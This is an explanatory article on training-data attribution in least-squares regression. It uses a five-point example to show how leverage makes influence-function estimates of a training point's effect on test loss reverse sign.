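# When removing a training point reverses its estimated effect on a test prediction in least-squares regression

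## Least squares, leave-one-out effects and the meaning of the sign

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a chosen output of the trained model, such as a prediction or the error on a test case. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect, which is the value of that output after refitting without the example, minus its value before. Refitting a large model once per example takes far too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the effect. Ordinary least-squares regression fits a line (or plane) by minimizing the sum of squared errors, and an exact formula gives the effect of deleting any one point. This makes least squares a good place to check the estimates, especially their sign, which indicates whether an example helped or hurt.

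The estimated effect can have the wrong sign even in a very small dataset. A straight line fitted to the five points (0, -0.2), (1, 1.2), (2, 2.2), (3, 2.8) and (9, 4) predicts 3.2 at x = 6, where the true label is 4, so the squared error is 0.64. According to the influence-function score, the standard estimate in attribution work, the point at x = 9 is the most harmful of the five, and deleting it should reduce the squared error to about 0.28. But the line refitted without that point predicts 6 at x = 6, which raises the squared error to 4.

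This is a sign reversal, meaning that the actual effect of removal has the opposite sign to the estimate. The model has two coefficients and an exact solution, so neither noise in the training nor failure to converge can explain the reversal. The explanation comes from the removal formula, which uses a few quantities from the full fit.

### The full fit

Let $X$ be the matrix with one row (1, x) per training point, $y$ the column of labels, and a prime the transpose. The least-squares coefficients are $(X'X)^{-1}X'y$, which give the line 0.8 + 0.4x for the five points. A point's residual, $e_i$, is its label minus the full fit's prediction for it.

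| x | Label | Fitted value | Residual $e_i$ | Leverage $h_i$ | Cross-leverage $c_i$ at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.2 | 0.8 | -1.0 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 4 | 4.4 | -0.4 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The leverage of point i is $h_i = x_i'(X'X)^{-1}x_i$, where $x_i$ is the i-th row of $X$ written as a column. *Influential Points*, a Penn State lesson on regression diagnostics, explains it as the weight of a point's label in that point's own fitted value. Raising the label at x = 9 by one raises the line there by 0.92. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, add up to the number of coefficients (2 here), and depend only on the inputs. For a straight line fitted to these five inputs, whose mean is 3, the formula reduces to $0.2 + (x-3)^2/50$, so the far point has nearly half of the total leverage.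 A common rule of thumb flags any leverage above three times the average, but with five points and two coefficients that threshold is 1.2, which no leverage can reach. The looser threshold of twice the average, 0.8, flags the point at x = 9. According to the lesson, high leverage only gives a point the potential for influence, because whether it actually moves the line also depends on its label.

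Cross-leverage does the same job for a prediction somewhere else. With $x_t$ for the column (1, 6), it is $c_i = x_t'(X'X)^{-1}x_i$, the weight of training label i in the prediction at the test input. The prediction is just the weighted sum of the labels:

$$0.02(-0.2) + 0.08(1.2) + 0.14(2.2) + 0.20(2.8) + 0.56(4) = 3.2$$

The weights sum to 1 because the line has an intercept, so adding one to every label raises the whole line by one. Individual weights can be negative. At x = 7, for instance, the point at x = 0 has a weight of -0.04, so raising its label would lower the prediction. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (Grens, Simões and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition, in a penalised form of regression, to trace predicted exoplanet spectra back to individual training examples.

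Two more quantities concern the test point. The test residual, $r$, is the test label minus the prediction, 4 - 3.2 = 0.8, and the squared test loss is $r^2$, or 0.64. (Some texts put a factor of one half in front of the squared loss. That rescales the effects on the loss and changes no sign.)

### From deleted cases to influence functions

Statisticians first studied the effect of single points because they worried about outliers, since even one can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), several early methods looked for the most likely outlier. They assumed normally distributed data with one shifted mean, and so chose the point with the largest absolute residual. In the five-point dataset, that is the point at x = 0. Its label has a weight of 0.02 in the prediction at x = 6, so it hardly affects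 that prediction.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring the damage directly. Delete a point, refit, and see how far the coefficients move:

$$D_i = \frac{(b_{(-i)} - b)'\,X'X\,(b_{(-i)} - b)}{p\,s^2}$$

Here $b$ and $b_{(-i)}$ are the coefficients with and without point i, $p$ is the number of coefficients and $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. Cook compared the result with the confidence region around the full fit, and wanted the estimate to stay well inside the 10% region after each deletion. He also showed that the result can be calculated from the full fit, without running a new regression for each deleted point.

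One of his examples, a set of US economic data for 1947 to 1962, shows why it helps to combine residual and leverage. The year with the largest distance was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, but it had neither the largest studentized residual (a residual divided by its standard error) nor the largest leverage.

For the five points here, Cook's distance is about 16 for the point at x = 9 and below 0.7 for each of the others, so it correctly singles out that point. Because it is a squared distance, it does not show the direction of the effect. Cook also gave a version for the prediction at a single chosen input, which is very nearly the quantity that attribution needs, but that version is squared too. Both versions can help an analyst find suspicious records, but neither can show whether a record helps.

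The sign of a point's estimated effect comes from a derivative. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treated an estimator as a function of the data distribution and studied what is essentially its first derivative. Hampel was working in robust statistics, the study of estimators that remain reliable when some of the data are bad. In a finite dataset, the equivalent is to change one point's weight by a tiny amount and see how the fit changes. Others later tried to build regression diagnostics on this idea, but Cook (1986) thought the influence curve might hinder more than help there.

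It reached machine learning largely through Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They wanted to know how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had never been there, without retraining for every point. So they added a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss of one point $z_i$ in the training objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i,\theta)$$

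At $\epsilon = 0$ the minimiser is the full fit. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the point's weight is zero and the minimiser is the fit without it. The influence of the point on the test loss is the derivative of that loss with respect to $\epsilon$, taken at $\epsilon = 0$:

$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})'\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

where the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Koh and Liang credit the underlying result for the parameters to Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Multiplying the influence by $-1/n$ gives the first-order estimate of removal. It takes the slope at full weight and extrapolates it all the way to zero weight.

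For squared loss, the two gradients are $-2r\,x_t$ and $-2e_i\,x_i$, and the Hessian is $2X'X/n$. The influence is therefore $-2n\,r\,c_i e_i$, and the first-order estimate of the change in test loss from removing point $i$ is $2\,r\,c_i e_i$. For the five points, in order of x, the estimates are -0.032, 0, 0.134, 0.256 and -0.358, the last of which is the one in the puzzle.

The method can be accurate. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression trained on images of handwritten digits. They retrained the model without each of the 500 training points with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, removing one point at a time. The estimated changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

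Later work addresses the same question for larger models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) motivates the method by pointing to mislabelled examples in data scraped from the web. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list debugging, data curation and payment of rights holders among the uses, and note that retraining once per training example is infeasible for language models. If someone deletes or pays for an example because of its score, getting the sign wrong is worse than getting the size wrong.

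### What a positive score means

The meaning of a score's sign depends on which output the score concerns and whether it describes adding or removing the point, and papers differ on both.

Deleting the training point at x = 9 raises the prediction at x = 6 from 3.2 to 6, whatever the test label is. The change in test loss does depend on the label. If the label is 4, the loss rises from 0.64 to 4, but if the label is 6, the loss falls from 7.84 to zero. "Helpful" and "harmful" therefore make sense only for the loss. Koh and Liang use the terms this way, calling a training point helpful if removing it raises the test loss and harmful if removing it lowers the test loss.

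Grens and colleagues score the prediction because their model is meant for a space mission, and no true spectra will be available in flight. They call a point "harmful" when the product of its influence on the prediction and its training residual is large in absolute value, but they note that such a point need not make the prediction worse. In the five-point dataset, their measure without the penalty term is largest for the point at x = 3 (0.128, against 0.090 for the point at x = 9). Yet deleting the point at x = 3 raises the test loss from 0.64 to 1, so the point is helpful in Koh and Liang's sense.

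Papers also use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang measure how the test loss changes when a point gets more weight, so a positive value marks a harmful point, and the point at x = 9 scores +1.79. Sindlinger and colleagues measure the effect of less weight, which flips the sign, as they point out in a footnote; before they normalise the gradients, the same point would score -1.79. Hammoudeh and Lowd call a point a proponent if it improves the quality measure and give it a positive score, whereas in *Integrated Influence* (2025) the proponents are the points with the most negative scores. *CUPID* (2025), a method for curating robot training data, estimates how excluding an example changes a performance metric. If higher is better on that metric, a positive score marks an example that the model would do better without.

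The convention in the regression literature is to subtract the fit without the point from the fit with it. Penn State defines the "difference in fits" this way. At x = 9, the fitted value is 4.4 with the last point and 9 without it, so the unscaled difference is -4.6. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) uses the same order for coefficients, which makes the last point's influence on the slope 0.4 - 1 = -0.6.

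The sign convention can change even within a single paper. Grens and colleagues treat influence on the loss as positive when including the point raises the loss, but influence on the prediction as positive when removing the point raises the prediction. They also define the training residual as prediction minus truth, the reverse of the usual order, so putting ordinary residuals into their formula flips the sign of every score.

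*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) notes that the main conventions differ only by a global change of sign or scale. Such differences do not explain the reversal in the five-point dataset, where the estimated and actual values of the same quantity have opposite signs. Reversing the sign convention flips both values, so they still disagree.

From here on, an effect is the value after removal minus the value before, so a positive effect means that removing the point raises the prediction or the test loss. A point is helpful if removing it raises the test loss. For the point at x = 9, the first-order estimate has the correct sign for the change in the prediction but the wrong sign for the change in the test loss. The estimated change in the prediction is +0.224 and the actual change is +2.8, while the estimated change in the loss is -0.358 and the actual change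 is +3.36.

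## The exact change in a test prediction when one point is removed

For the point at x = 9, the estimated change in the prediction (+0.224) and the actual change (+2.8) differ by a factor of 12.5, which is 1/(1 - 0.92), where 0.92 is the point's leverage. The same relation holds for every point in every least-squares fit. If $p_i$ is the change in the test prediction when point i is removed, then

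$$p_i = -\frac{c_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}$$

For the point at x = 9 the formula gives -(0.56)(-0.4)/0.08 = 2.8, exactly the rise from 3.2 to 6.

### Deriving the formula

Write $A$ for $X'X$. Both $A$ and $X'y$ are sums with one term per training point: $A$ adds up the matrices $x_jx_j'$, and $X'y$ adds up the vectors $x_jy_j$. Deleting point i subtracts one term from each sum, so the refitted coefficients are

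$$b_{(-i)} = (A - x_ix_i')^{-1}(X'y - x_iy_i)$$

The only awkward part is the new inverse. The matrix $x_ix_i'$ has rank one (all its columns are multiples of $x_i$), and for changes of that kind the Sherman-Morrison identity gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

$$(A - x_ix_i')^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}x_ix_i'A^{-1}}{1-h_i}$$

To check this, multiply the right-hand side by $A - x_ix_i'$. Since $x_i'A^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage $h_i$, the product is the identity matrix plus $x_ix_i'A^{-1}$ times

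$$\frac{1}{1-h_i} - 1 - \frac{h_i}{1-h_i} = 0$$

Now substitute the new inverse and multiply out. The full fit's coefficients are $b = A^{-1}X'y$ and its prediction for point i is $\hat y_i = x_i'b$, so

$$b_{(-i)} = b - A^{-1}x_iy_i + \frac{A^{-1}x_i\,\hat y_i}{1-h_i} - \frac{A^{-1}x_i\,h_iy_i}{1-h_i}$$

The two terms containing $y_i$ add up to $-A^{-1}x_iy_i/(1-h_i)$. Together with the term containing $\hat y_i$ they leave the residual:

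$$b_{(-i)} - b = -\frac{A^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}$$

The prediction at the test input is $x_t'b$. Multiplying both sides by $x_t'$ turns $A^{-1}x_i$ into the cross-leverage $c_i$ and gives the formula for $p_i$.

For the point at x = 9, $A^{-1}x_i$ is (-0.16, 0.12) and $e_i/(1-h_i)$ is -5, so removing the point changes the intercept by -0.8 and the slope by +0.6. The fitted line changes from y = 0.8 + 0.4x to y = x.

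*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to papers from 1974 and 1977, the second by Cook. *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) uses the same new inverse to show that removing a high-leverage point can make the coefficient estimates much less precise, because the inverse is proportional to their covariance matrix. In the example here, removing the point at x = 9 increases the variance of the slope tenfold for a given error variance. This loss of precision is a reason not to delete a point just because it has a large effect.

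Sign conventions differ here too. Hu and colleagues define the residual as prediction minus label, and Hoaglin and Welsch subtract the refitted coefficients from the full ones, so neither formula has a minus sign. *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (2024), on regression with privacy guarantees, uses both conventions, so its formula should have a minus sign, but the printed one doesn't. The omission doesn't matter there, because the paper uses only the size of the change to decide how much noise will hide one person's presence in the data.

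### What each factor does

A point with a positive residual lies above the line and pulls the line up at its own input. At that input the cross-leverage equals the leverage, so removing the point changes the fitted value by $-h_ie_i/(1-h_i)$. With an intercept, leverage is at least 1/n, so if the residual is nonzero, this change has the opposite sign and the line always moves away from the deleted label. Removing the point at x = 9, whose label is 4, raises the fitted value there from 4.4 to 9.

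The test input usually differs from $x_i$. Removing the point moves the test prediction in the same direction as the fitted value at $x_i$ if the cross-leverage $c_i$ is positive, and in the opposite direction if $c_i$ is negative.

The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ only magnifies. It is at least 1 whenever the leverage is below 1. (At a leverage of exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, a case for the section on ridge regression.) The factor corrects for something misleading about residuals. A high-leverage point draws the line towards itself, so its residual in the full fit is small however badly it disagrees with the other points. Carnegie Mellon's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, shows how to undo this. Take the fitted value, subtract the part that came from the point's own label, and rescale so that the remaining weights sum to 1. At x = 9 this gives

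$$\frac{4.4 - 0.92 \times 4}{1 - 0.92} = 9$$

So the label is 5 below the line through the other four points, although the point's residual from the full fit is only -0.4. In general, $e_i/(1-h_i)$ is point i's residual from the line fitted without it.

This also gives a quicker way to see where the whole formula comes from. Suppose we keep the point at x = 9 but change its label from 4 to 9. The point now lies on the line that best fits the other four, so that line is also the best fit to all five. Raising the label by 5 therefore has the same effect on the line as deleting the point. The label has a weight of 0.56 in the prediction at x = 6, so either change raises that prediction by 0.56 × 5 = 2.8.

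For the test input at x = 6, the five points give:

| Removed point | First-order estimate $-c_ie_i$ | Factor $1/(1-h_i)$ | Exact change $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | +0.020 | 1.61 | +0.032 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| x = 2 | -0.084 | 1.28 | -0.108 |
| x = 3 | -0.160 | 1.25 | -0.200 |
| x = 9 | +0.224 | 12.5 | +2.800 |

The first-order estimate of the change in the prediction is $-c_ie_i$, the exact change without the magnifying factor. It can be far too small, but it always has the right sign. (The same is not true of the test loss, which depends on the square of the error.)

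The sign is right at every stage of the removal too. Suppose we take away only a fraction $\delta$ of the point's weight. The same algebra gives a change of

$$-\frac{\delta\,c_ie_i}{1-\delta h_i}$$

For the point at x = 9, removing half the weight raises the prediction by 0.21, removing 90% raises it by 1.17, and removing all of it raises it by 2.8. More than half of the change comes from removing the last tenth of the weight. The first-order estimate is based on the rate of change at full weight, where removing a little weight hardly moves the fitted line.

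Taking more derivatives improves the estimate, but slowly in this case. The magnifying factor is the sum of the series $1 + h_i + h_i^2 + \dots$, and Hu and colleagues prove that stopping after k terms gives the k-th order Taylor approximation. All the terms are positive, so every approximation has the correct sign. But at a leverage of 0.92, each term is only 8% smaller than the one before. The second-order estimate is 0.43, and the tenth-order estimate is only 1.58.

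### Where the old and new lines cross

With one predictor and an intercept, the cross-leverage has a simple form, which Hoaglin and Welsch give for pairs of training points:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_t-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{S_{xx}}$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_i$ are the test and training inputs, $\bar x$ is the mean training input (3), and $S_{xx}$ is the sum of squared deviations from it (50). The first term is the label's share in the overall height of the line. The second comes from its share in the slope, which matters more the further the test input is from the mean. Both terms are positive if the two inputs are on the same side of the mean. If they are on opposite sides, the second term is negative, and it outweighs the first when the inputs are far enough from the mean.

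The weight of the point at x = 9 is therefore $0.2 + 0.12(x_t - 3)$, which is zero at $x_t = 4/3$. For any point that is not at the mean, the zero is at

$$\bar x - \frac{S_{xx}}{n(x_i-\bar x)}$$

The label of point i has no weight in the prediction at this input, so deleting the point can't change the prediction, and the old and new lines must cross there. In the example, 0.8 + 0.4x and y = x both equal 4/3 at x = 4/3. Removing the point at x = 9 raises predictions to the right of the crossing (from 3.2 to 6 at x = 6) and lowers them to the left (from 0.8 to 0 at x = 0), so the sign of the change for the same removed point depends on the test input.

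A small change in the test input can change whether removing a point raises or lowers the prediction. The fitted lines with and without the point at x = 0 cross at about x = 6.33, which is why that point's weight at x = 6 is only 0.02. Removing it raises the prediction at x = 6 from 3.2 to 3.23 but lowers the prediction at x = 7 from 3.6 to 3.54. For the point at x = 2, the lines cross at x = 13, beyond all the data, so removing it lowers every prediction within the range of the training inputs.

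The point at x = 3 is at the mean, so it has the same weight, 0.2, in every prediction. Removing it shifts the line from 0.8 + 0.4x to the parallel line 0.6 + 0.4x, which lowers every prediction by 0.2.

The crossing is always on the opposite side of the mean from the removed point, and the product of their distances from the mean is $S_{xx}/n$, the variance of the inputs (10 here). The point at x = 9 is 6 from the mean, so its crossing is 5/3 from the mean. The point at x = 2 is 1 from the mean, so its crossing is 10 from the mean. The farther the removed point is from the mean, the closer its crossing is to the mean.

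These crossings are the main subject of a few papers. Levy (2020), in *Curious Pivot Points of Least-Squares Regression*, builds on work by Carl Lutzer and considers repeating a data point instead of deleting it. However many times the point is repeated, the regression line moves towards it by turning about the same fixed point. Levy's formula for this pivot looks different from the one above, but it must give the same result, because repeating a point and deleting it both just change its weight. For the point at x = 9, both formulas give 4/3. When the repeated point is at the mean, Levy's formula divides by zero, and Levy suggests thinking of the line as pivoting at infinity.

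The height of the pivot does not depend on the removed point's label either. Whatever the label of the point at x = 9, the fitted line goes through (4/3, 4/3). The label only affects the line's slope. The pivot is a weighted average of the other points, with weights proportional to their signed horizontal distances from the removed point. If the removed point is the leftmost or rightmost, all these weights are positive, so the pivot falls within the range of the other inputs. (Levy proves that with four points, the pivot of an outermost point is inside the triangle formed by the other three.) Removing an outermost point with a nonzero residual therefore always raises the line over one part of the data and lowers it over another.

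Pivots still have few practical uses. *Pivot Points in Bivariate Linear Regression* (Lutzer and Farnsworth, 2021) uses them to shorten the calculation when a new observation arrives. *Fixed Points in Linear Regression* (Farnsworth, 2025) examines their role in regression diagnostics and describes a mechanical device, built from linkages, that models them.

### Several predictors

With more than one predictor there is no single crossing point, but the formula for the cross-leverage has the same structure:

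$$c_i = \frac{1}{n} + z_t'S^{-1}z_i$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_i$ are the test and training inputs after subtracting the predictor means, and $S$ is the matrix of sums of squares and cross-products of the centered training inputs. The second term is the inner product of $z_t$ and $z_i$ after rescaling by $S^{-1}$, and the rescaling can change its sign.

Take 100 training points with two predictors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Let one training input be (1, 0) and the test input (1, 2). Their ordinary dot product is 1, so they seem to point in roughly the same direction. The rescaled product is

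$$\frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{1 - 0.9\times 2}{1-0.9^2} = -0.042$$

Adding 1/n gives a cross-leverage of about -0.032. If this training point lies above the fitted plane, removing it raises the test prediction.

The reason is clearer if we describe each input by the sum and the difference of its two predictors. Because the predictors are strongly correlated, the variance of the difference is 19 times smaller than that of the sum. Both inputs have a positive sum, but their differences have opposite signs because the first predictor is larger in the training input and the second is larger in the test input. The rescaling divides by the variance in each direction, so the difference counts 19 times as much, relative to the sum, as it would in a dot product. Two inputs can therefore look similar and still have a negative cross-leverage. Similarly, according to Carnegie Mellon, being far from the centre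 affects leverage more along directions in which the data vary little.

Hoaglin and Welsch found a case of this kind in real measurements. Their data are ten wooden beams, with strength as the label and specific gravity and moisture content as the predictors. Eight of the beams lie along a rough sloping band when plotted by the two predictors, with beams 1 and 4 on opposite sides of it. The cross-leverage between those two is -0.274. Beam 1 has a residual of -0.444 and a leverage of 0.418, so removing it changes the fitted strength of beam 4 by

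$$-\frac{(-0.274)(-0.444)}{1-0.418} = -0.21$$

At beam 1 itself, the same removal raises the fitted strength by 0.32.

A regression coefficient is a special case of a prediction. The slope of a line is $x_t'b$ when $x_t$ is the unit vector (0, 1). In a model with an intercept, the first entry of every actual input is 1, but the derivation doesn't require this. For the point at x = 9, the "cross-leverage" for the slope is (9 - 3)/50 = 0.12, and the change is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, as before. So the first-order estimate also has the right sign for any single coefficient.

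The beams show how the sign works for coefficients. Beams 1 and 4 both lie below the fitted plane, and one might expect their removal to have similar effects. In fact each removal moves all three coefficients in the opposite direction to the other:

| Coefficient | All ten beams | Without beam 1 | Without beam 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 10.30 | 7.59 | 12.41 |
| Specific gravity | 8.50 | 10.27 | 6.80 |
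| Moisture content | -0.27 | -0.07 | -0.39 |

Removing beam 1 shrinks the estimated effect of moisture to about a quarter of its size, and removing beam 4 increases it by nearly half. Hoaglin and Welsch put most of these changes at 1 to 1.5 standard errors and were reluctant to keep either beam in the fit.

### Leverage and the most influential point

First-order estimates can have the correct sign for every point and still rank the points in the wrong order. The magnifying factor differs from point to point, so a point with a modest estimate and high leverage can have a larger effect than the point with the largest estimate. Hu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that using the estimates can lead to choosing the wrong point. They dispute the view, often held by researchers, that influence functions are an accurate substitute for retraining when the model is linear.

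The task is to find the training point whose removal raises a test prediction the most. ZAMinfluence, the algorithm under study, ranks points by the first-order estimate of this change. In the proof, all labels lie exactly on a plane except the first, which is too low by some amount, and the last, which is too low by p times that amount. The test input is a weighted average of the first and last inputs, with weights 1 and p. No other point has a positive estimate, so the first and last points are the only candidates. The theorem assumes that the first point has higher leverage than the last.

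The estimates then give the wrong order whenever the last point's estimate is larger than the first's, but by a factor of less than

$$\frac{1-h_n}{1-h_1}$$

The assumption about leverage makes this ratio greater than 1. As p varies, the ratio of the two estimates moves continuously from zero to infinity, so for some p it falls between 1 and the first ratio. For such a p, ZAMinfluence selects the last point, although removing the first would raise the prediction more.

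The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. The labels and the test input are chosen to produce the failure, and the proof does not show how often it happens in ordinary data. Hu and colleagues point out that, by continuity, the failure persists for a range of test inputs, not just the chosen one.

The five-point dataset has such a range, even though nobody chose its labels to produce one. At a test input of x = 3, every label has a weight of 0.2. The first-order estimate is +0.2 for removing the point at x = 0 and +0.08 for removing the point at x = 9, so the first looks 2.5 times as influential. The actual changes are +0.32 and +1. For every test input between about 2.1 and 4.1, the point at x = 0 has the largest estimated increase, but removing the point at x = 9 actually raises the prediction most. At x = 6, the estimated order is correct.

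If all the leverages were equal, the factor would be the same for every point and the order could not change. In some datasets, the leverages are nearly equal. McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models*, studied regressions in which random noise had corrupted some of the inputs. Leverage differed little between corrupted and clean points, so most of the variation in influence came from the residuals. One of their methods for avoiding corrupted points therefore ignores leverage and samples points with probability inversely proportional to the squared residual. It worked well in their experiments.

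In linear regression, dividing each estimate by $1-h_i$ makes it exact, so there is little need to rely on leverages being similar. McWilliams and colleagues note that computing the leverages and residuals for all the points takes about as much computation as one least-squares fit. According to Hu and colleagues, exact individual effects generally can't be computed as efficiently for more complicated models.

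## Why full removal can reverse the estimated effect on test loss

The first-order estimate always has the right sign for the change in a prediction. But most recent influence work measures the loss on the query, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, and the estimated change in loss can have the wrong sign because the prediction can overshoot the label. For example, removing the point at x = 9 moves the prediction at x = 6 from 3.2 to 6, past the label of 4. The estimated change in loss is negative because the prediction initially moves toward the label, but full removal increases the error from 0.8 to 2.

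### The midpoint rule

Before the removal, the error at the test input is $r$. The removal changes the prediction by $p_i$, so the new error is $r - p_i$ and the squared loss changes by

$$(r-p_i)^2 - r^2 = p_i^2 - 2rp_i$$

For the point at x = 9 this is 7.84 - 4.48 = 3.36, the rise from 0.64 to 4.

The right-hand side equals $p_i(p_i-2r)$, which is negative only if $p_i$ lies between 0 and $2r$. So a point is harmful exactly when removing it moves the prediction towards the test label by less than twice the gap. The gap here is 0.8, so any rise of less than 1.6 would have lowered the loss, but the actual rise is 2.8, so removal increases the loss. If the full fit predicts the test label exactly, every point whose removal changes the prediction is helpful.

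An equivalent rule needs only the two predictions. A point is harmful if the test label is nearer to the new prediction than to the old one, and helpful if it is nearer to the old one. For the point at x = 9 the predictions are 3.2 and 6, so the dividing line is their midpoint, 4.6:

| Test label | Loss with the point | Loss without it | Actual change | First-order estimate | The point is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
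| 3 | 0.04 | 9 | +8.96 | +0.090 | helpful |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | +3.36 | -0.358 | helpful |
| 4.6 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 | -0.627 | neutral |
| 5 | 3.24 | 1 | -2.24 | -0.806 | harmful |

The first-order estimate, $2rc_ie_i$, changes sign where $r$ does, when the test label equals the old prediction of 3.2. The actual effect changes sign at 4.6, the midpoint between the old and new predictions. The estimate therefore has the wrong sign for every test label between 3.2 and 4.6.

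Each training point has its own interval of this kind, running from the old prediction to that point's midpoint, so its width is half the size of $p_i$. With the test label back at 4, the five points give:

| Removed point | New prediction | Midpoint | First-order estimate | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 3.232 | 3.216 | -0.032 | -0.051 |
| x = 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 3.092 | 3.146 | +0.134 | +0.184 |
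| x = 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.256 | +0.360 |
| x = 9 | 6.0 | 4.6 | -0.358 | +3.360 |

Only the estimate for the point at x = 9 has the wrong sign. The other points' intervals are narrow, and the label of 4 is well outside them. A label of 3.15 would give the estimate for the point at x = 3 the wrong sign, but the loss would rise only from 0.0025 to 0.0225.

### What the estimate leaves out

Besides extrapolating the path of the fitted parameters in a straight line, the influence score makes another linear approximation. As Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out, it also treats the loss as a straight-line function of the parameters. In least squares, substituting $p_i = -c_ie_i/(1-h_i)$ into the exact change shows what each approximation costs:

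$$p_i^2 - 2rp_i = \frac{2rc_ie_i}{1-h_i} + \frac{(c_ie_i)^2}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ corrects the path, and the squared term accounts for the curvature of the loss. Since we can include or omit either correction, there are four possible estimates. For the point at x = 9 they are:

| Estimate | Formula | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | $2rc_ie_i$ | -0.358 |
| Leverage correction only | $2rc_ie_i/(1-h_i)$ | -4.48 |
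| Loss curvature only | $2rc_ie_i + (c_ie_i)^2$ | -0.308 |
| Both (exact) | $2rc_ie_i/(1-h_i) + (c_ie_i)^2/(1-h_i)^2$ | +3.36 |

The second of these values, a decrease of 4.48, is impossible because the loss starts at 0.64 and can't go below zero. The leverage correction gives the right change in the prediction (2.8), but the calculation assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial rate of 1.6 per unit of prediction. The loss actually falls more and more slowly until the prediction reaches 4, and then it rises.

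Including only the curvature of the loss also fails. It would allow for an overshoot, but the estimated rise of 0.224 is too small to take the prediction past the label.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) splits the error of influence estimates into the same two parts for a much wider class of models. In the example, leverage contributes -4.12 to the error and the curvature of the loss contributes +7.84. Because these have opposite signs, correcting only one can make the estimate worse. The uncorrected estimate is off by 3.72, and correcting for leverage alone increases the error to 7.84.

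Multiplying by $1/(1-h_i)$ never changes the sign of the estimate, so a leverage correction can't fix a reversal. But the size of the corrected estimate can be used to detect one. The effect reverses when the prediction change exceeds twice the gap, which happens exactly when the corrected estimate is a drop of more than four times the starting loss. Here the estimated drop is seven times the starting loss, so the effect reverses.

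Published corrections differ in which of these parts they include. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a modified influence function that, for linear regression, multiplies the estimated parameter change by $1/(1-h_i)$. For a single removed point, this is the same as a Newton step, which estimates the refitted parameters while also accounting for the change in curvature when the point is removed. According to Koh and colleagues, the Newton step is exact when the training loss is quadratic, so evaluating the test loss at those parameters gives +3.36. But multiplying an already computed score for the test loss by the same factor gives -4.48.

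Koh and colleagues also tried the reverse combination, estimating the parameters to first order and then evaluating the loss at those estimates. They suggest this as a way to reduce the error from a curved loss. In the example, it gives -0.308. Heo and colleagues' correction gives the same value for a single point because squared loss has no terms beyond the second order. They designed the correction for groups, where the squared term also captures how the removed points' effects combine.

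They contrast it with an earlier second-order method by Basu and colleagues, which refines only the parameter path. For a single point in least squares, such a refinement replaces $1/(1-h_i)$ with $1+h_i$. If the loss is still approximated linearly, the estimate for the point at x = 9 becomes -0.69, which still has the wrong sign and exceeds the largest possible drop in the loss.

### A threshold for leverage

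We can also state the condition for a reversal in terms of leverage. Suppose the first-order estimate for a point is negative, so that the point looks harmful. Removing it then moves the prediction towards the test label, and the only question is whether the move is more than twice the gap:

$$\frac{|c_ie_i|}{1-h_i} > 2|r|$$

Solving for the leverage gives

$$h_i > 1 - \frac{|c_ie_i|}{2|r|}$$

A point with a harmful score is helpful if its leverage exceeds this threshold. The point at x = 9 is helpful despite its harmful score, because its leverage of 0.92 is above its threshold of 1 - 0.224/1.6 = 0.86. The point at x = 0 also has a harmful score, but its leverage of 0.38 is below its threshold of 0.9875, so it is harmful.

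The threshold varies with the test label. For the point at x = 9, it is 0.86 if the label is 4, 0.92 if the label is 4.6, and about 0.94 if the label is 5. The leverage stays at 0.92, so the threshold rises above the leverage as the test label increases, and the score changes from wrong to right.

No fixed cut-off for leverage can therefore separate safe scores from unsafe ones. High leverage does not reverse the sign if the full fit is far enough from the test label. If $|r|$ is less than half of $|c_ie_i|$, the threshold is negative and every leverage exceeds it. In that case, even the uncorrected estimate of the prediction change overshoots the label by enough to raise the loss, so including the curvature of the loss would give the correct sign.

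The threshold is a test for a given dataset. It doesn't show what would happen if we moved a point to increase its leverage, because moving the point would also change its cross-leverage and residual.

### The error runs one way

All the reversals so far are cases in which a point looks harmful but is helpful. The opposite error can't occur. To see why, write the exact change as

$$\frac{\text{first-order estimate}}{1-h_i} + p_i^2$$

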